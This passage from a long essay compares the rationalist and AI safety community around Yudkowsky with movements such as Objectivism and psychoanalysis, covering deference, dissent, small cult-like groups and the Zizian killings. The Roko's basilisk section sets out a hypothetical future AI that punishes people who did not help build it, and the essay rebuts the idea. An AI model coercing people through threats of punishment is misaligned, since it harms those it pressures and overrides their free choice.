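MIRI went further in 2018, when it published the first two of six planned printed volumes. According to *Announcing a new edition of “Rationality”* (2018), readers of the ebook had asked for a version less faithful to the original posts. The editors rewrote much of the opening series, cut all but one essay from another, and added glossaries. Rand's estate had also altered her journals for publication, but readers could not tell. MIRI announced its changes, and readers could still compare the new edition with the original posts online.

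The other four volumes were supposed to follow within months. About three years later, a reader asked in the comments on LessWrong's announcement of the new edition what had happened to them. A member of the site's team replied that they might come out in the next year, or might never come out.

Another commenter there mentioned that the 2015 book had a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt it for non-commercial purposes if they give credit and share the result on the same terms. One user has put the whole book on a separate website with a nicer layout. So nobody has the power over this text that Peikoff had over Rand's papers, and a reader could legally publish a corrected version of the Sequences.

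### A canon without a second version

LessWrong describes Yudkowsky's essays as its "foundational texts" and offers a selection of 50 that takes about eight hours to read. The essays also shape conversation among people who have not read them. One reader who went through the selection after moving to Berkeley had already picked up many of the ideas from friends and colleagues, who mentioned the essays all the time.

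Some readers find it odd that so little has replaced the Sequences. One pointed out on LessWrong that Yudkowsky had ended them by saying that much about rationality remained to be discovered, and that more than ten years later one might expect at least some work on a second version. Others replied that editors were working on it, and that cutting is hard because the essays approach the same few ideas from many directions until a reader absorbs them. That explains why an editor would hesitate to cut, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the essays haven't been updated.

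*Curating “The Epistemic Sequences”*, posted on the site that Yudkowsky founded, made the more radical proposal of putting his essays on what to believe into a separate collection. It reasoned that these essays rest on logic, probability and statistics, which many fields have tested, while his essays on how to behave, such as those on heroism and humility, rest on ethics and decision theory, where much less is settled. It called the second group's influence at worst "inspiring of toxic relationships and civilizational disintegration". In the comments, a reader broadly agreed and had stopped recommending the Sequences for that reason.

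### When the psychology failed to replicate

The Sequences relied heavily on experimental psychology. After they were published, in the early 2010s, researchers began to repeat well-known experiments on a large scale and could not reproduce many of the results, a problem that became known as the *replication crisis*. LessWrong's *Replication Crisis* acknowledges that early posts on the site cited some of these results. The best-known failures involved *priming*, the supposed effect of slight cues on behaviour. In one famous experiment, people who had just read words associated with old age walked more slowly.

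*RAZ errata*, MIRI's public list of errors in the 2015 book, consists mostly of typos, but it also covers the Robbers Cave experiment, in which researchers divided 22 boys at a summer camp into two groups. Yudkowsky had joked that the division was enough to start a conflict. The list notes that the psychologist behind the experiment had earlier tried something similar at another camp, where the boys banded together against the experimenters. It recommends more scepticism and caveats, and adds that the Stanford Prison Experiment "has more or less fallen apart".

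The best piece of checking came from a reader of the 2018 edition, who found a mistake in the introduction, written by Bensinger. Bensinger asks whether a shy stranger is more likely to be a librarian or a salesperson. Most people say librarian, which he calls a mistake because America has 75 salespeople for every librarian. The reader objected that this ratio alone does not settle the question. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the stranger is a librarian rather than a salesperson are 1/75 multiplied by how many times as common shyness is among librarians. If 60% of librarians and 10% of salespeople were shy, the odds would be 6 to 75, and "salesperson" would be the better guess. "Librarian" would be the better guess if shyness were more than 75 times as common among librarians.

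"Salesperson" is probably still the right answer, because a seventy-fivefold difference in shyness is hard to believe. But people who say "librarian" may know that librarians are rare and overestimate how shy they are, which is a different error from the one the text was illustrating. The reader followed the citations back to a textbook and then to the original research, and found no figures on shyness. The book had repeated the textbook's example without checking it, and the reader found the problem by following the book's own advice to check one's beliefs.

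Nobody has gone through every study in the Sequences. One user set up tools for doing so and reported that no one had ever offered to help, since the work would be thankless. A commenter under *Schools Proliferating Without Practicioners* thought that the central advice, to keep several hypotheses in play and not get attached to one, had aged well, but that the reporting on scientific controversies had aged badly. The commenter said that anyone who learns from the Sequences today will pick up an "archaic slant" that experts don't share, and that losing it had taken some effort and embarrassment.

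The crisis probably changed the community's habits more than its texts. Early rationalists hoped that knowing about biases would make them much better thinkers, but by 2009 Scott Alexander had pointed out that there was little sign of this. As the psychology research lost credibility, many turned from training themselves to publicly criticising studies and one another's arguments.

### Voting on what has lasted

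Since 2019, LessWrong's users have held an annual review to decide which newer posts deserve to last. They consider posts that are at least a year old, when the first excitement has worn off. According to LessWrong, nominations are followed by four weeks of discussion, and a post needs at least one written review to reach the final vote. That vote is quadratic, so each additional vote for the same post takes more points than the one before. In the textbook version, one vote takes one point, two take four and three take nine, so people can strongly support a few posts only by giving up much of their influence over the others.

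The first review covered posts from 2018 and was open only to users with at least 1,000 points of *karma*, a score based on other users' votes. The organisers later let more people vote. The first review's winners, more than forty essays from over 2,000 posts, became a printed book, which an outside computer scientist assessed (Gasarch, *Review of A Map that Reflects the Territory*). By 2024 the site had gathered the top 50 posts from each year into six online "books" (kave, 2024, *Announcing 'The LeastWrong' and review winner post pages*). Ninety-four people wrote reviews for the round covering posts from 2024.

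Korzybski's Institute and Rand's heirs had no comparable process. Because of it, the community's later canon has many authors, and readers can vote a post down where its author can see. But the process only goes back to 2018, so the Sequences have never been through it. The votes also reflect what regular users value, and they may well have learned what to value from Yudkowsky.

Dogmatic movements don't usually honour a rebuttal alongside the founder's text, but LessWrong users did so in the early voting on posts from 2022. According to *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023), users nominated 339 posts, and Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", a list of reasons to expect disaster, and his "Death with Dignity" came first and second in the early voting. "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", a reply by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, came fourth.

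### Who certifies a rationalist?

Rationalists have no membership roll, licence or examination, and people can call themselves rationalists without having read Yudkowsky. A candidate psychoanalyst needed her institute's approval and a Scientology auditor needed Hubbard's certificate, but rationalists mostly earn their living in ordinary jobs. Many rationalist and effective altruist organisations hire partly by blinded work tests, which make it harder to reward loyalty because the marker grades a few hours' work without knowing who did it.

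Informal approval still matters. About a decade ago, a young man posted on LessWrong to ask whether he had become a cultist. He had left Christianity, discovered the Sequences and accepted Yudkowsky's favoured interpretation of quantum mechanics on trust, although he could not follow the physics. He noticed that he tolerated insults to himself but had threatened to cut someone off for insulting LessWrong.

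The replies were mostly sensible. One user told the young man to calm down and stop looking for a god, and jokingly prescribed three books by other authors as "penance". But the same user asked him to stop writing about LessWrong elsewhere until one of his posts had earned ten karma points, which would suggest that he finally understood the site. This treated karma as a kind of certification, though he was free to ignore the request. Another commenter had met people in Berkeley who seemed to assume that whatever Yudkowsky said must be true, and who got a bit angry at the suggestion that he might be wrong.

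### How much should people defer to him?

In his 2022 post, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel set out to lower Yudkowsky's standing as a forecaster. He pointed out that in 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought his small team would probably build a smarter-than-human AI by about 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and acknowledged that Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made the first prediction. But he complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken such misses into account, and that new members often didn't know about them.

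The post is weaker evidence about deference than about forecasts, because Garfinkel relied on anecdotes and his own impression of the community. He had encountered the view that Yudkowsky was virtually the only person who could think clearly about the subject, but he could not say how many people held it. He also said that Yudkowsky was not asking anyone to defer to him and had often warned against it.

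The AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote the main reply. He agreed that many people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight, but he still voted the post down. He told Garfinkel to expect a mixed record from someone exploring new subjects, and added that people with clean records have often just avoided making big claims. He thought readers should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then take his general outlook very seriously.

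Ngo illustrated this with a project that is worth funding only if Yudkowsky's main claims are true. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of them and everyone else in the field puts them at 10%. For someone who picks one side, the project's estimated value is nine times higher if they pick Yudkowsky's. Ngo would instead halve Yudkowsky's confidence to 45% and give him 30% of the weight. The result is 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 20%, which is only about twice the 10% they would get by ignoring him. Exactly how far anyone trusts Yudkowsky then matters much less.

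Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the exact numbers could matter enormously. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, then work to stop a pandemic from causing extinction can help in only one future out of 10,000. If the risk from AI is below 50%, the same work loses less than half its value. A funder who adopted Yudkowsky's estimate instead of Shah's would therefore stop funding pandemic work.

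Shah's point seems right for people dividing a budget, and Ngo's for researchers choosing which ideas to look into. For the comparison with older movements, it matters more that both thought Yudkowsky was overconfident, said so under their own names, and went on working in the field. One commenter was surprised that the forum's rules allowed such a post, but others answered that banning it would do far more harm.

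### Deference that nobody declares

Garfinkel also worried about deference cascades, in which one person trusts Yudkowsky, a second trusts the first, and a third sees two people who seem to agree independently. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work at MIRI, gave an example from his own experience in *The problem of graceful deference* (2025). When people asked him in about 2016 why he was studying decision theory, he gave a chain of technical reasons. He now wishes he had said that it was mainly because Yudkowsky was working on it, and because it seemed interesting and he knew maths. The technical reasons were also true, but they obscured how he had come to choose the subject.

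He thinks that, as a result, many people made the same mistake of putting too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build dangerous AI. His modest remedy is that people can go on deferring as long as they say so, because saying "I think this mainly because Yudkowsky does" gives others a definite person to argue with.

This is the best first-hand evidence of deference among the people closest to Yudkowsky, and it resembles the pattern he described in "Guardians of Ayn Rand", where followers adopt the leader's view and then find reasons for it. A big difference is that Benson-Tilsen, who still considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject, told dozens of newcomers between 2016 and 2019 to stop trying so hard to defer. He also thought that a salary from MIRI obliged him, if anything, to think for himself rather than to agree.

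Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, was less forgiving in the comments. He thought Yudkowsky's strategy had flaws that were obvious at the time, such as the belief that a small team could win a race to build AI while also making it safe, and he had written against it then. He partly blamed Yudkowsky for the deference, because Yudkowsky wrote so confidently and did not openly push back when people followed him. Benson-Tilsen replied that everyone has to defer on most questions, especially a young person who is new to a field.

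Dai asked why so many capable people had missed mistakes he could see, and suggested that the cause might be a halo effect, their youth or a wish to follow someone. Benson-Tilsen called it a good question but off topic, and it is still unanswered. After their exchange went badly, Benson-Tilsen banned Dai from commenting on his posts because of how Dai had interpreted him, not because of the criticism of Yudkowsky.

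### Zack Davis

The blogger Zack Davis has written the fullest account of trusting Yudkowsky and then ceasing to. He says he had belonged to a "robot cult" for his whole adult life and had put faith in Yudkowsky as Catholics do in the Pope. He lost that faith over a question about language. In the Sequences, Yudkowsky had argued at length that words can be wrong, for example when a category lumps together things that have little in common. But years later, during a public argument about gender, he wrote that people who insist on a particular meaning for a word are not defending truth.

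Davis saw this as a reversal in emphasis and practice, if not an outright contradiction. He concluded that Yudkowsky was avoiding a politically dangerous subject. He was most upset that the damage had spread from that subject to a dry point of philosophy, on which he had expected Yudkowsky to be reliable.

Some readers thought Davis had gone too far. One asked how he had ruled out the possibility that Yudkowsky was keeping quiet to protect work he sincerely believed in. Davis answered that he was alleging nothing worse than that. He also admitted that several of his paragraphs were terribly written, and replaced them. When the reader asked how he had come to trust Yudkowsky so completely, Davis answered that Yudkowsky encourages it. Garfinkel had written that Yudkowsky discourages it. Both could be right, since a writer can warn against deference and still write in a way that invites it.

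Davis's story is one man's, and he cared about the subject far more than most. How others treated him afterwards is better evidence about the community. He carried on posting, and in the review of posts from 2024 other users disagreed with his reviews more than with anyone else's. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* reported this and thanked him for it, unlike members of Rand's circle who fell out with her, who got no such thanks. It also mentioned that one of his reviews had changed how the organiser voted.

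### What can be counted

The only large survey figures on who has read the Sequences are old. In 2011 LessWrong's community survey drew 1,090 answers.

| How much of the Sequences respondents had read (2011) | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never looked at them | 89 | 8% |
| A quick glance | 234 | 21% |
| About a quarter | 170 | 16% |
| About half | 169 | 16% |
| About three-quarters | 167 | 15% |
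| Almost all | 253 | 23% |

Even when the essays were only a few years old, nearly a third of the people keen enough to fill in a survey had read almost none of them. This fits Raymond's impression that nobody had to read them to be accepted. But reading is a poor measure of deference, since a critic may have read every essay and a devoted follower may have learned the ideas from friends.

Later surveys are hard to compare with this one. *2022 Survey Results* reports that the number of responses peaked at 3,083 in 2016, fell to 61 in 2020 and was 186 in 2022. The 2023 survey got 558, partly because Screwtape advertised it in new places (Screwtape, 2024, *2023 Survey Results*). Volunteers ran the survey again in 2025. Respondents to all of these surveys were self-selected.

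Researchers' estimates of the danger are a more direct test, because people who copied Yudkowsky would give numbers close to his. Bensinger surveyed people working on AI risk in 2021 and received 44 anonymous replies. The median respondent put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI that does not do what its makers intended at about 30%. One respondent from MIRI answered 98% and 96% to the survey's two questions, and at least one reader guessed that this was Yudkowsky. Most of the field evidently did not adopt his level of confidence. They may still have got from him the belief that the danger is worth a career, but a survey of this kind cannot show whether they deferred to him or were persuaded by his arguments.

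Votes on LessWrong suggest the same. A 2023 post arguing against Yudkowsky's case for doom has 110 points there. Another post from that year, "Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong", has 47 points on the Effective Altruism Forum and minus 32 on LessWrong. LessWrong users may simply have thought the second post was worse, but they seem more willing to accept an argument against one of his conclusions than an attack on his judgement.

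In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. Rationalists' reactions were mixed. Buck Shlegeris, who runs an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, thought the first two parts were the best introduction to the problem for general readers and the last part was pretty bad. Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk*, a magazine close to the community, complained that the book relied on a sudden leap in AI's abilities without properly defending the idea. Others defended the book warmly. Readers who didn't write reviews may have been more deferential.

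Yudkowsky was still one of the most popular writers on LessWrong at the end of 2025. *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025), his essay on staying sane while expecting the end of the world, headed the site's list for December, above a post with 407 points. In January 2026 people on the Effective Altruism Forum were again arguing about how far to trust him. One participant, who otherwise defended the community's standards, thought Yudkowsky's reasoning had got worse in recent years under the stress of expecting disaster. A harsher critic accused Yudkowsky of having quietly changed his mind about deep learning years earlier, but then went back to the old conversations, found that the accusation rested on a faulty memory of them, and crossed it out.

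## How has the rationalist and AI safety tradition handled dissent and splits?

People who criticise Yudkowsky on LessWrong now mostly risk downvotes and a long argument. In 2010 he ran the site and could delete what critics wrote, and one deletion still affects how outsiders see the movement. Since then some members have drifted away, a few have ended up in abusive or violent groups, and AI safety researchers have split over whether to work for AI companies.

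### Roko's basilisk

The deleted post grew out of *Newcomb's problem*, a puzzle that Yudkowsky had popularised in the Sequences. A being that predicts people's choices very accurately offers someone two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if the being predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both. Yudkowsky would take one box, because people who choose that way end up rich. On this view, a person's choice can matter through another mind's prediction of it, even if the person and that mind never interact.

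In July 2010 a regular contributor who called himself Roko applied this reasoning to a future AI. He supposed that people would one day build a benevolent AI, and that each day of delay would cost lives. The AI would want people in the past to have worked harder on building it. It couldn't change the past, but people who expected it to punish slackers might work harder beforehand, so it might have a reason to carry out the punishment. People who had never thought of this could not be influenced by it, so the AI would have no reason to punish them. By this logic, just reading Roko's argument put the reader in danger, and others later named it "Roko's basilisk" after the monster that kills with a look.

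The argument has serious flaws. Once the AI exists, punishing people who didn't help uses resources without changing anything. The threat also works only if people today can predict in detail what a mind far more capable than theirs will do. And anyone who firmly ignores such threats gives the AI no reason to make them.

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, partly in capital letters, deleted the post and banned the topic from the site. In 2014 he said on Reddit that he had never thought the argument was correct. He had been shocked that someone would publish an idea they believed was dangerous, and he worried that a sounder version might exist. He also said that shouting at Roko and deleting the post had been foolish. LessWrong lifted the ban in 2015.

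Roko left the site and removed his other posts, though he was posting there again under the same name in the 2020s. The idea badly frightened some readers. The ban probably made things worse for them, because nobody could post objections on the site where those readers were most likely to look. The ban also made the idea famous, and many journalists assumed that Yudkowsky had suppressed it because he believed it.

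Yudkowsky's ban on discussing Roko's basilisk was censorship by a founder, and for about five years nobody on LessWrong could overrule him. But he banned a topic he thought might hurt readers, and he didn't suppress criticism of himself. In 2012 the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky posted a long case against donating to Yudkowsky's institute, and it became one of the highest-rated posts on the site. Yudkowsky also never asked anyone to avoid Roko, whereas Rand asked readers to condemn the Brandens in her 1968 letter.

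### The postrationalists

Other members lost faith in what the method could deliver. From the early 2010s, some called themselves postrationalists, or "postrats". They had no founder, organisation or canon, but by 2021 they had hundreds of thousands of Twitter followers between them, according to *Why I'm Not A Postrat* (2021), an anonymous essay by a critic who grants much of their case.

The essay describes two early hopes. One was *systematic winning*. In a letter to the New York group, Yudkowsky wrote that rationalists would become "awesome" and invent and test methods to make others awesome too. The other was *raising the sanity waterline*, which meant spreading habits of thought, such as asking what counts as evidence, until superstition could no longer survive among people who had them.

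The main objection to systematic winning is that much of life is a contest. If someone finds a better way to train for the Olympics or pick shares, rivals copy it and the advantage disappears. The essay also quotes the writer Sonya Mann, who argued that people benefit from true beliefs only when they act on them and suffer for being wrong, and that on other matters they benefit from believing whatever is fashionable. As for the sanity waterline, social media rewarded outrage over careful argument, and the replication crisis cast doubt on the science that people were supposed to believe.

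The point about contests holds for share prices, but not for most of what people want from self-improvement. Someone who learns to sleep better or choose a cheaper mortgage still gains if all the neighbours do the same. So competition can explain why rationality did not make its students rich, but not why they would fail to gain in these everyday ways.

The essay compares the promise of winning to a prosperity gospel, which promises believers wealth, and describes it as reasonable that people left when the promise was not fulfilled. They lost very little by leaving. Postrationalists kept mixing with rationalists online and in person, and Yudkowsky's best-known response to them was a 2020 joke that they were "way too post to have a shared thesis". Freud, by contrast, issued a decree against members who joined Adler's new group.

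The postrationalists were also easy to tolerate. They did not claim to be Yudkowsky's true heirs, so this was not a schism, and they were not competing with him for donors or for the name "rationalist". Because the rationalist movement certifies nobody, it also had little to take away from them.

### Three groups that went wrong

A few people who came to the community for help ended up much worse off. The fullest account of what happened to them is *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an article by Brennan, a rationalist, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in August 2025. Brennan counted perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. Some apparently did no harm, and the article concentrates on three that did.

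Leverage Research was an independent research organisation that set out to explain all of human psychology. Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival led by Brent Dill, whom the article calls an alleged rapist. The Zizians, named after the blogger Ziz LaSota, are a loose group of vegan anarchists whom the authorities have linked to six violent deaths.

Brennan interviewed ten people associated with groups of this kind, and others who remembered the early community. The interviewees included Brennan's exes, former clients and the father of their child's best friend. Some of them probably talked to Brennan because of these ties and would have refused a stranger. The ties could also have made Brennan gentler on the wider community, which the article describes as "remarkably functional". Ten interviews cannot show how common such groups are. One interviewee suspected that rationalists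 are no more dysfunctional than other people, only dysfunctional in more interesting ways, and the article does not rule this out.

Most of the interviewees thought the groups' beliefs had caused most of the damage, though they admitted that isolation and pressure had made things worse. Many academics instead treat such beliefs as excuses and attribute the real control to threats, lost sleep or a manipulative leader.

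Leverage's main belief was "Connection Theory", which was supposed to explain how a person's goals and beliefs fit together. In one exercise, members resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. A member who was briefly annoyed with a partner might report not loving them, and end the relationship as a result. When the theory turned out to be incomplete, researchers moved on to bodywork, and some concluded that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Eventually members had to work around one another's beliefs about demons and magic even to decide who would pick up the groceries, and factions fought one another with occult rituals.

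Hubbard's Dianetics developed similarly. Each time auditors failed to produce a "clear", they searched further back in a person's past, until they reached past lives. Leverage, however, had no equivalent of Hubbard. The interviewees were clear that no single person was to blame, and in the worst research groups the trainers suffered too. One trainer would break a colleague down in a six-hour session and then lie awake with panic attacks from her own sessions.

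Black Lotus did depend on one man, Dill, who taught that people are selfish and always hide their real motives. If an outsider was popular or respected, he would point out, or invent, a way they were exploiting weaker people. A follower who believed this could not use anyone's good reputation as evidence against it, much as Freud's patients could not use their objections as evidence against his interpretations. One interviewee thought this cynicism had done more harm than the sexual violations or the pressure to take drugs.

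When a follower objected to something Dill had done, Dill asked several others for their opinion. If three said he was wrong and one agreed with him, he sent the one who agreed to talk to the objector. The objector then heard only support for Dill, although most of the group privately shared the objection.

### What the worst groups had in common

Brennan got the most telling answers by asking people what they had done all day. People in the groups that went wrong had talked about psychology and each other. One person remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip showed an intention to let down one's comrades. People from healthier groups recalled learning to drive, playing games about probability and, once, cooking about thirty eggs in a wok.

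One of the healthier groups was Benton House, the first rationalist group house. Mike Blume arrived there depressed, lonely and unemployed, and believed as fervently as anyone that the future depended on what he did each morning. With the community's help he learned real skills and became less depressed and more stable, and he now works as a programmer. The same contrast appeared inside Leverage, where a group developing a cryptocurrency stayed fairly normal while those that spent their days on long psychological sessions did not. CFAR also worked on people's minds, but it tried out most new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped those that did not seem to help.

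These comparisons are more informative than a list of the worst cases because they include groups that turned out well, which the early studies of labour repression lacked. But they do not prove that practical work protects people, because steadier members may have chosen the practical projects, and everyone was recalling events after learning how they ended.

Some members also found it much harder to leave than others. Many of those who came to harm were mentally ill, traumatised, unemployed or barely able to pay Bay Area rents, and transgender people whose families had rejected them were especially likely to be involved. At Leverage, researchers lived together and mostly dated one another, and the organisation provided their meals, transport and help in a mental health crisis. Someone who left could lose their job, home and most of their friends at once. A candidate in a psychoanalytic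 institute risked her career by offending her analyst, but she could still have a home life outside the institute.

Leverage's research groups hid their work even from each other, which made problems harder to notice and prevented the healthier groups from acting as a check. The wider community unintentionally added to the isolation. People from Leverage found they had to defend or apologise for their employer at parties, so they went to fewer of them. Brennan therefore recommends staying friends with people in such groups and not making them defend the group.

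### Raw material for a cult?

Several of Brennan's interviewees said the Sequences provide the raw material for a cult. According to the article, the essays imply that someone has worked out an art of thinking better, and that whoever learns it can be brilliant, successful and happy, and join the small elite who will shape humanity's future. Some readers arrive hoping for an authority who will fix their minds and give them a part in saving the world, but they find ordinary people whose tricks are mostly available from an introductory statistics course and a therapy workbook.

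Yet the article argues that Yudkowsky shows little interest in running a cult. He has kept out of community building, from Benton House to today's Lightcone. He spends his time with people who disagree with him, discourages members from isolating themselves, and rarely tells his fans to do anything except read his fiction.

That is a little too generous. *Why I'm Not A Postrat* quotes the last of the Sequences, in which Yudkowsky wrote that he had wagered 21 months on his readers' "active response" and that he hoped some would eventually do skilled work for the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. Still, asking for volunteers is far from controlling people's homes and friendships, and there is no evidence that he sought such control.

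Both claims can be true, because readers can want more from a founder than he is willing to give. His reluctance may even have left room for other teachers. Wallis noticed that members of loose groups are often more loyal to a local teacher than to the founder, and Dill was such a teacher. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor, who knew both Zizians and people at Leverage, told Brennan that some rationalists who reject the experts "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

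The Sequences cannot be the whole explanation, since many thousands of people have read them and only a handful of groups went wrong. Leverage made up its own psychology, and Dill took part of his from a role-playing game called *Mage: The Ascension*. Groups that obsess over their members' inner lives were common in the Bay Area long before LessWrong. The Sequences also contain warnings, including Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on "ethical injunctions", which are acts to refuse even when there seems to be a very good argument for them. Brennan wants rationalists to talk about these injunctions more.

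### The Zizians

LaSota moved to the Bay Area hoping to work on AI risk. She came to believe that the two halves of a person's brain can have different genders and values, and that one half can be good and the other evil. She and her friends accused MIRI and CFAR of discriminating against transgender women, misusing donations and ignoring animal suffering. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, tried to keep LaSota out of one programme because of LaSota's behaviour at earlier events, but a committee overruled Salamon. After more staff complained, CFAR stopped inviting LaSota. In 2019 she and three others protested outside a CFAR retreat in robes and masks, and police arrested them.

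CFAR's staff seem to have excluded LaSota mainly because of how she behaved, although she could say that they excluded a critic. Organisers need to be able to turn away people who frighten the other guests. In Rand's circle, by contrast, someone's taste in composers could count against them.

According to Brennan, the Zizians became violent because of an unusual decision theory under which they should always escalate when threatened. The theory belongs to the same family of ideas as Newcomb's problem. People gain nothing by threatening someone they can predict will never give in, so a reputation for always fighting back may prevent threats. But this works only if the other side can predict the response. A landlord owed rent or an officer stopping a car on a motorway knows nothing about the other person's decision theory, so the policy doesn't deter them and only leads to a fight.

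Some evidence supports this explanation. The Zizians had argued for the theory for years before anyone died, and Maximilian Snyder, whom prosecutors accuse of one of the killings, apparently had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. But Brennan concedes that anything written about the group's inner life is speculative. She adds that isolation and attempts to sleep with half the brain at a time probably damaged members' judgement. No court has yet tested any of these claims.

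The six people died in four incidents:

| Deaths | Who faces charges | Where the case stood in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian, an associate of the group, November 2022. The landlord Curtis Lind shot her after several people stabbed him | Two of Lind's alleged attackers, including Suri Dao | Trial due in January 2027 |
| Richard and Rita Zajko, December 2022 | Their daughter, Michelle Zajko | Charged in June 2026; she denies it |
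| Curtis Lind, January 2025, before he could testify about the first attack | Maximilian Snyder | Charged with murder |
| The border agent David Maland and Ophelia Bauckholt, another associate, in a shootout in Vermont, January 2025 | Teresa Youngblut, over Maland's death | Pleaded not guilty; no trial yet |

The cases have moved slowly. Courthouse News' *Judge halts case against Zizian murder suspect over competency concerns* (2025) reported that a judge suspended Dao's case in December 2025 over doubts about Dao's fitness to stand trial. Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, described a hearing in Youngblut's case that September, the first in over a year, at which the judge said she would start supervising how the government shares its evidence with the defence. Youngblut could face the death penalty.

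LaSota herself faces no murder charge. She is in custody in Maryland on a federal charge of having guns while a fugitive and state charges of trespassing and illegal possession of guns and drugs. Her lawyers say she rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends are a cult (ABC News, *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*, 2026). The court agreed in the spring to have her competency evaluated. By 12 November she was set to represent herself (Fenton, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, 2026). News outlets had by then reported no conviction for any of the six deaths.

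After his arrest, Snyder used a jail phone to dictate a long letter addressed to Yudkowsky, in which he called himself a former follower. Yudkowsky refused to read it, saying that an audience should not be a reward for crime. Unlike Peikoff and Freud, who could decide who belonged to their movements, Yudkowsky could only decline to answer Snyder, whom he had apparently never led.

### Working for the AI companies

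AI safety has a much larger split, which does fit the definition of a schism because both camps claim the same subject. They disagree about whether people who care about safety should work inside the companies building the most powerful AI or leave them.

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, took the second position in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. On 18 November a statement organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic in 2021, largely out of concern about safety. The Next Web reported that the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers also object that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center's newsletter reported more than 1,000 signatures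 within a week.

Safety staff who stay at AI companies can reply that the strongest models exist only inside the companies, where nobody outside can study or restrain them. They can also argue that if they left, less cautious people would do their jobs. Those who want them to leave answer that their presence makes the companies look responsible and their work makes the products easier to sell. Much of the disagreement is about whether safety staff can stop their employer when it matters.

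People with similar views of the danger have made different choices about working at AI companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction. According to the Center's newsletter, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk and stayed. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development, so open disagreement with the industry's direction is common among its staff.

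Dissent can still be risky. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that the three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

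Yudkowsky has no comparable power. He wants an international halt to the work these companies do, and thousands of people who have read him go to work there anyway. An employer can take away a researcher's salary and access to the best models, and a funder such as Coefficient Giving can decide which nonprofits grow. Employers and funders now hold most of the practical authority over careers in AI safety. Yudkowsky's influence is on what people fear, since both camps take seriously his warning that AI could kill everyone.

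Employers also differ from Freud and Rand in that they do not require staff to believe a doctrine. A researcher dismissed by one company can apply to another, or to a university or nonprofit, whereas the Brandens had no second Objectivist institute to join after 1968. But commercial secrecy leaves outsiders in much the same position as Rand's readers in 1968, since they cannot judge OpenAI's case against the three researchers without seeing what the researchers allegedly disclosed.

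## What predicts whether a founder-centred movement becomes dogmatic?

Most explanations of why a founder's followers become dogmatic come from people studying a single movement. Shermer, for example, wrote about Rand, and Kirsner about psychoanalysts. An explanation naturally fits the movement that suggested it, so a more useful test is whether it also fits other movements.

That test needs separate yes-or-no questions instead of broad labels such as "cult". *Sects and Cults*, an encyclopedia article on the sociology of religion, similarly called sociologists' types such as "church" and "sect" unwieldy and proposed comparing groups on separate variables.

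### Seven candidate predictors

Somebody has blamed each of these conditions for dogmatism, or for something close to it:

1. *The founder or the heirs own the texts.* Parille explained Peikoff's power over the Ayn Rand Institute this way.
2. *One body controls credentials and income.* Kirsner made this case about psychoanalytic institutes.
3. *Members live and work only with each other.* Brennan found this in some of the small rationalist groups that went wrong.
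4. *The doctrine claims certainty.* This was Shermer's explanation of Objectivism.
5. *No outside test can show failure.* Kirsner blamed this for analysts' fights over status. The sociologists Stark and Bainbridge made a related point about religious communes, which promise their main reward in the afterlife, so members cannot find out in this life that the promise was false.
6. *No rival centre of authority exists.* Wallis thought that a leader who turns a loose following into a sect has to remove or weaken "alternative loci of power", such as independent teachers.
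7. *Outsiders are hostile.* Wallis analysed Scientology's public conflicts of the 1960s with a model from the sociology of deviance. In this model, hostility pushes a group further from ordinary society, which provokes more hostility.

If a movement met one of these conditions and stayed open, that condition is not sufficient for dogmatism, and if a movement became dogmatic without meeting it, the condition is not necessary.

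The entries below are judgements about each movement in the years when it was settling how to treat dissent, roughly 1968 to 1989 for Objectivism and 1954 to 1965 for Dianetics. A question mark means a reasonable person could disagree with the entry. A rival centre is a body that claims the same founder or subject but that the founder or heirs cannot overrule.

| | General semantics | Psychoanalysis to 1939 | Psychoanalysis after 1939 | Objectivism | Dianetics | Nanotechnology | Rationalists |
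|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder or heirs own the texts | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| One body controls credentials and income | No | No? | Yes | No? | Yes | No | No |
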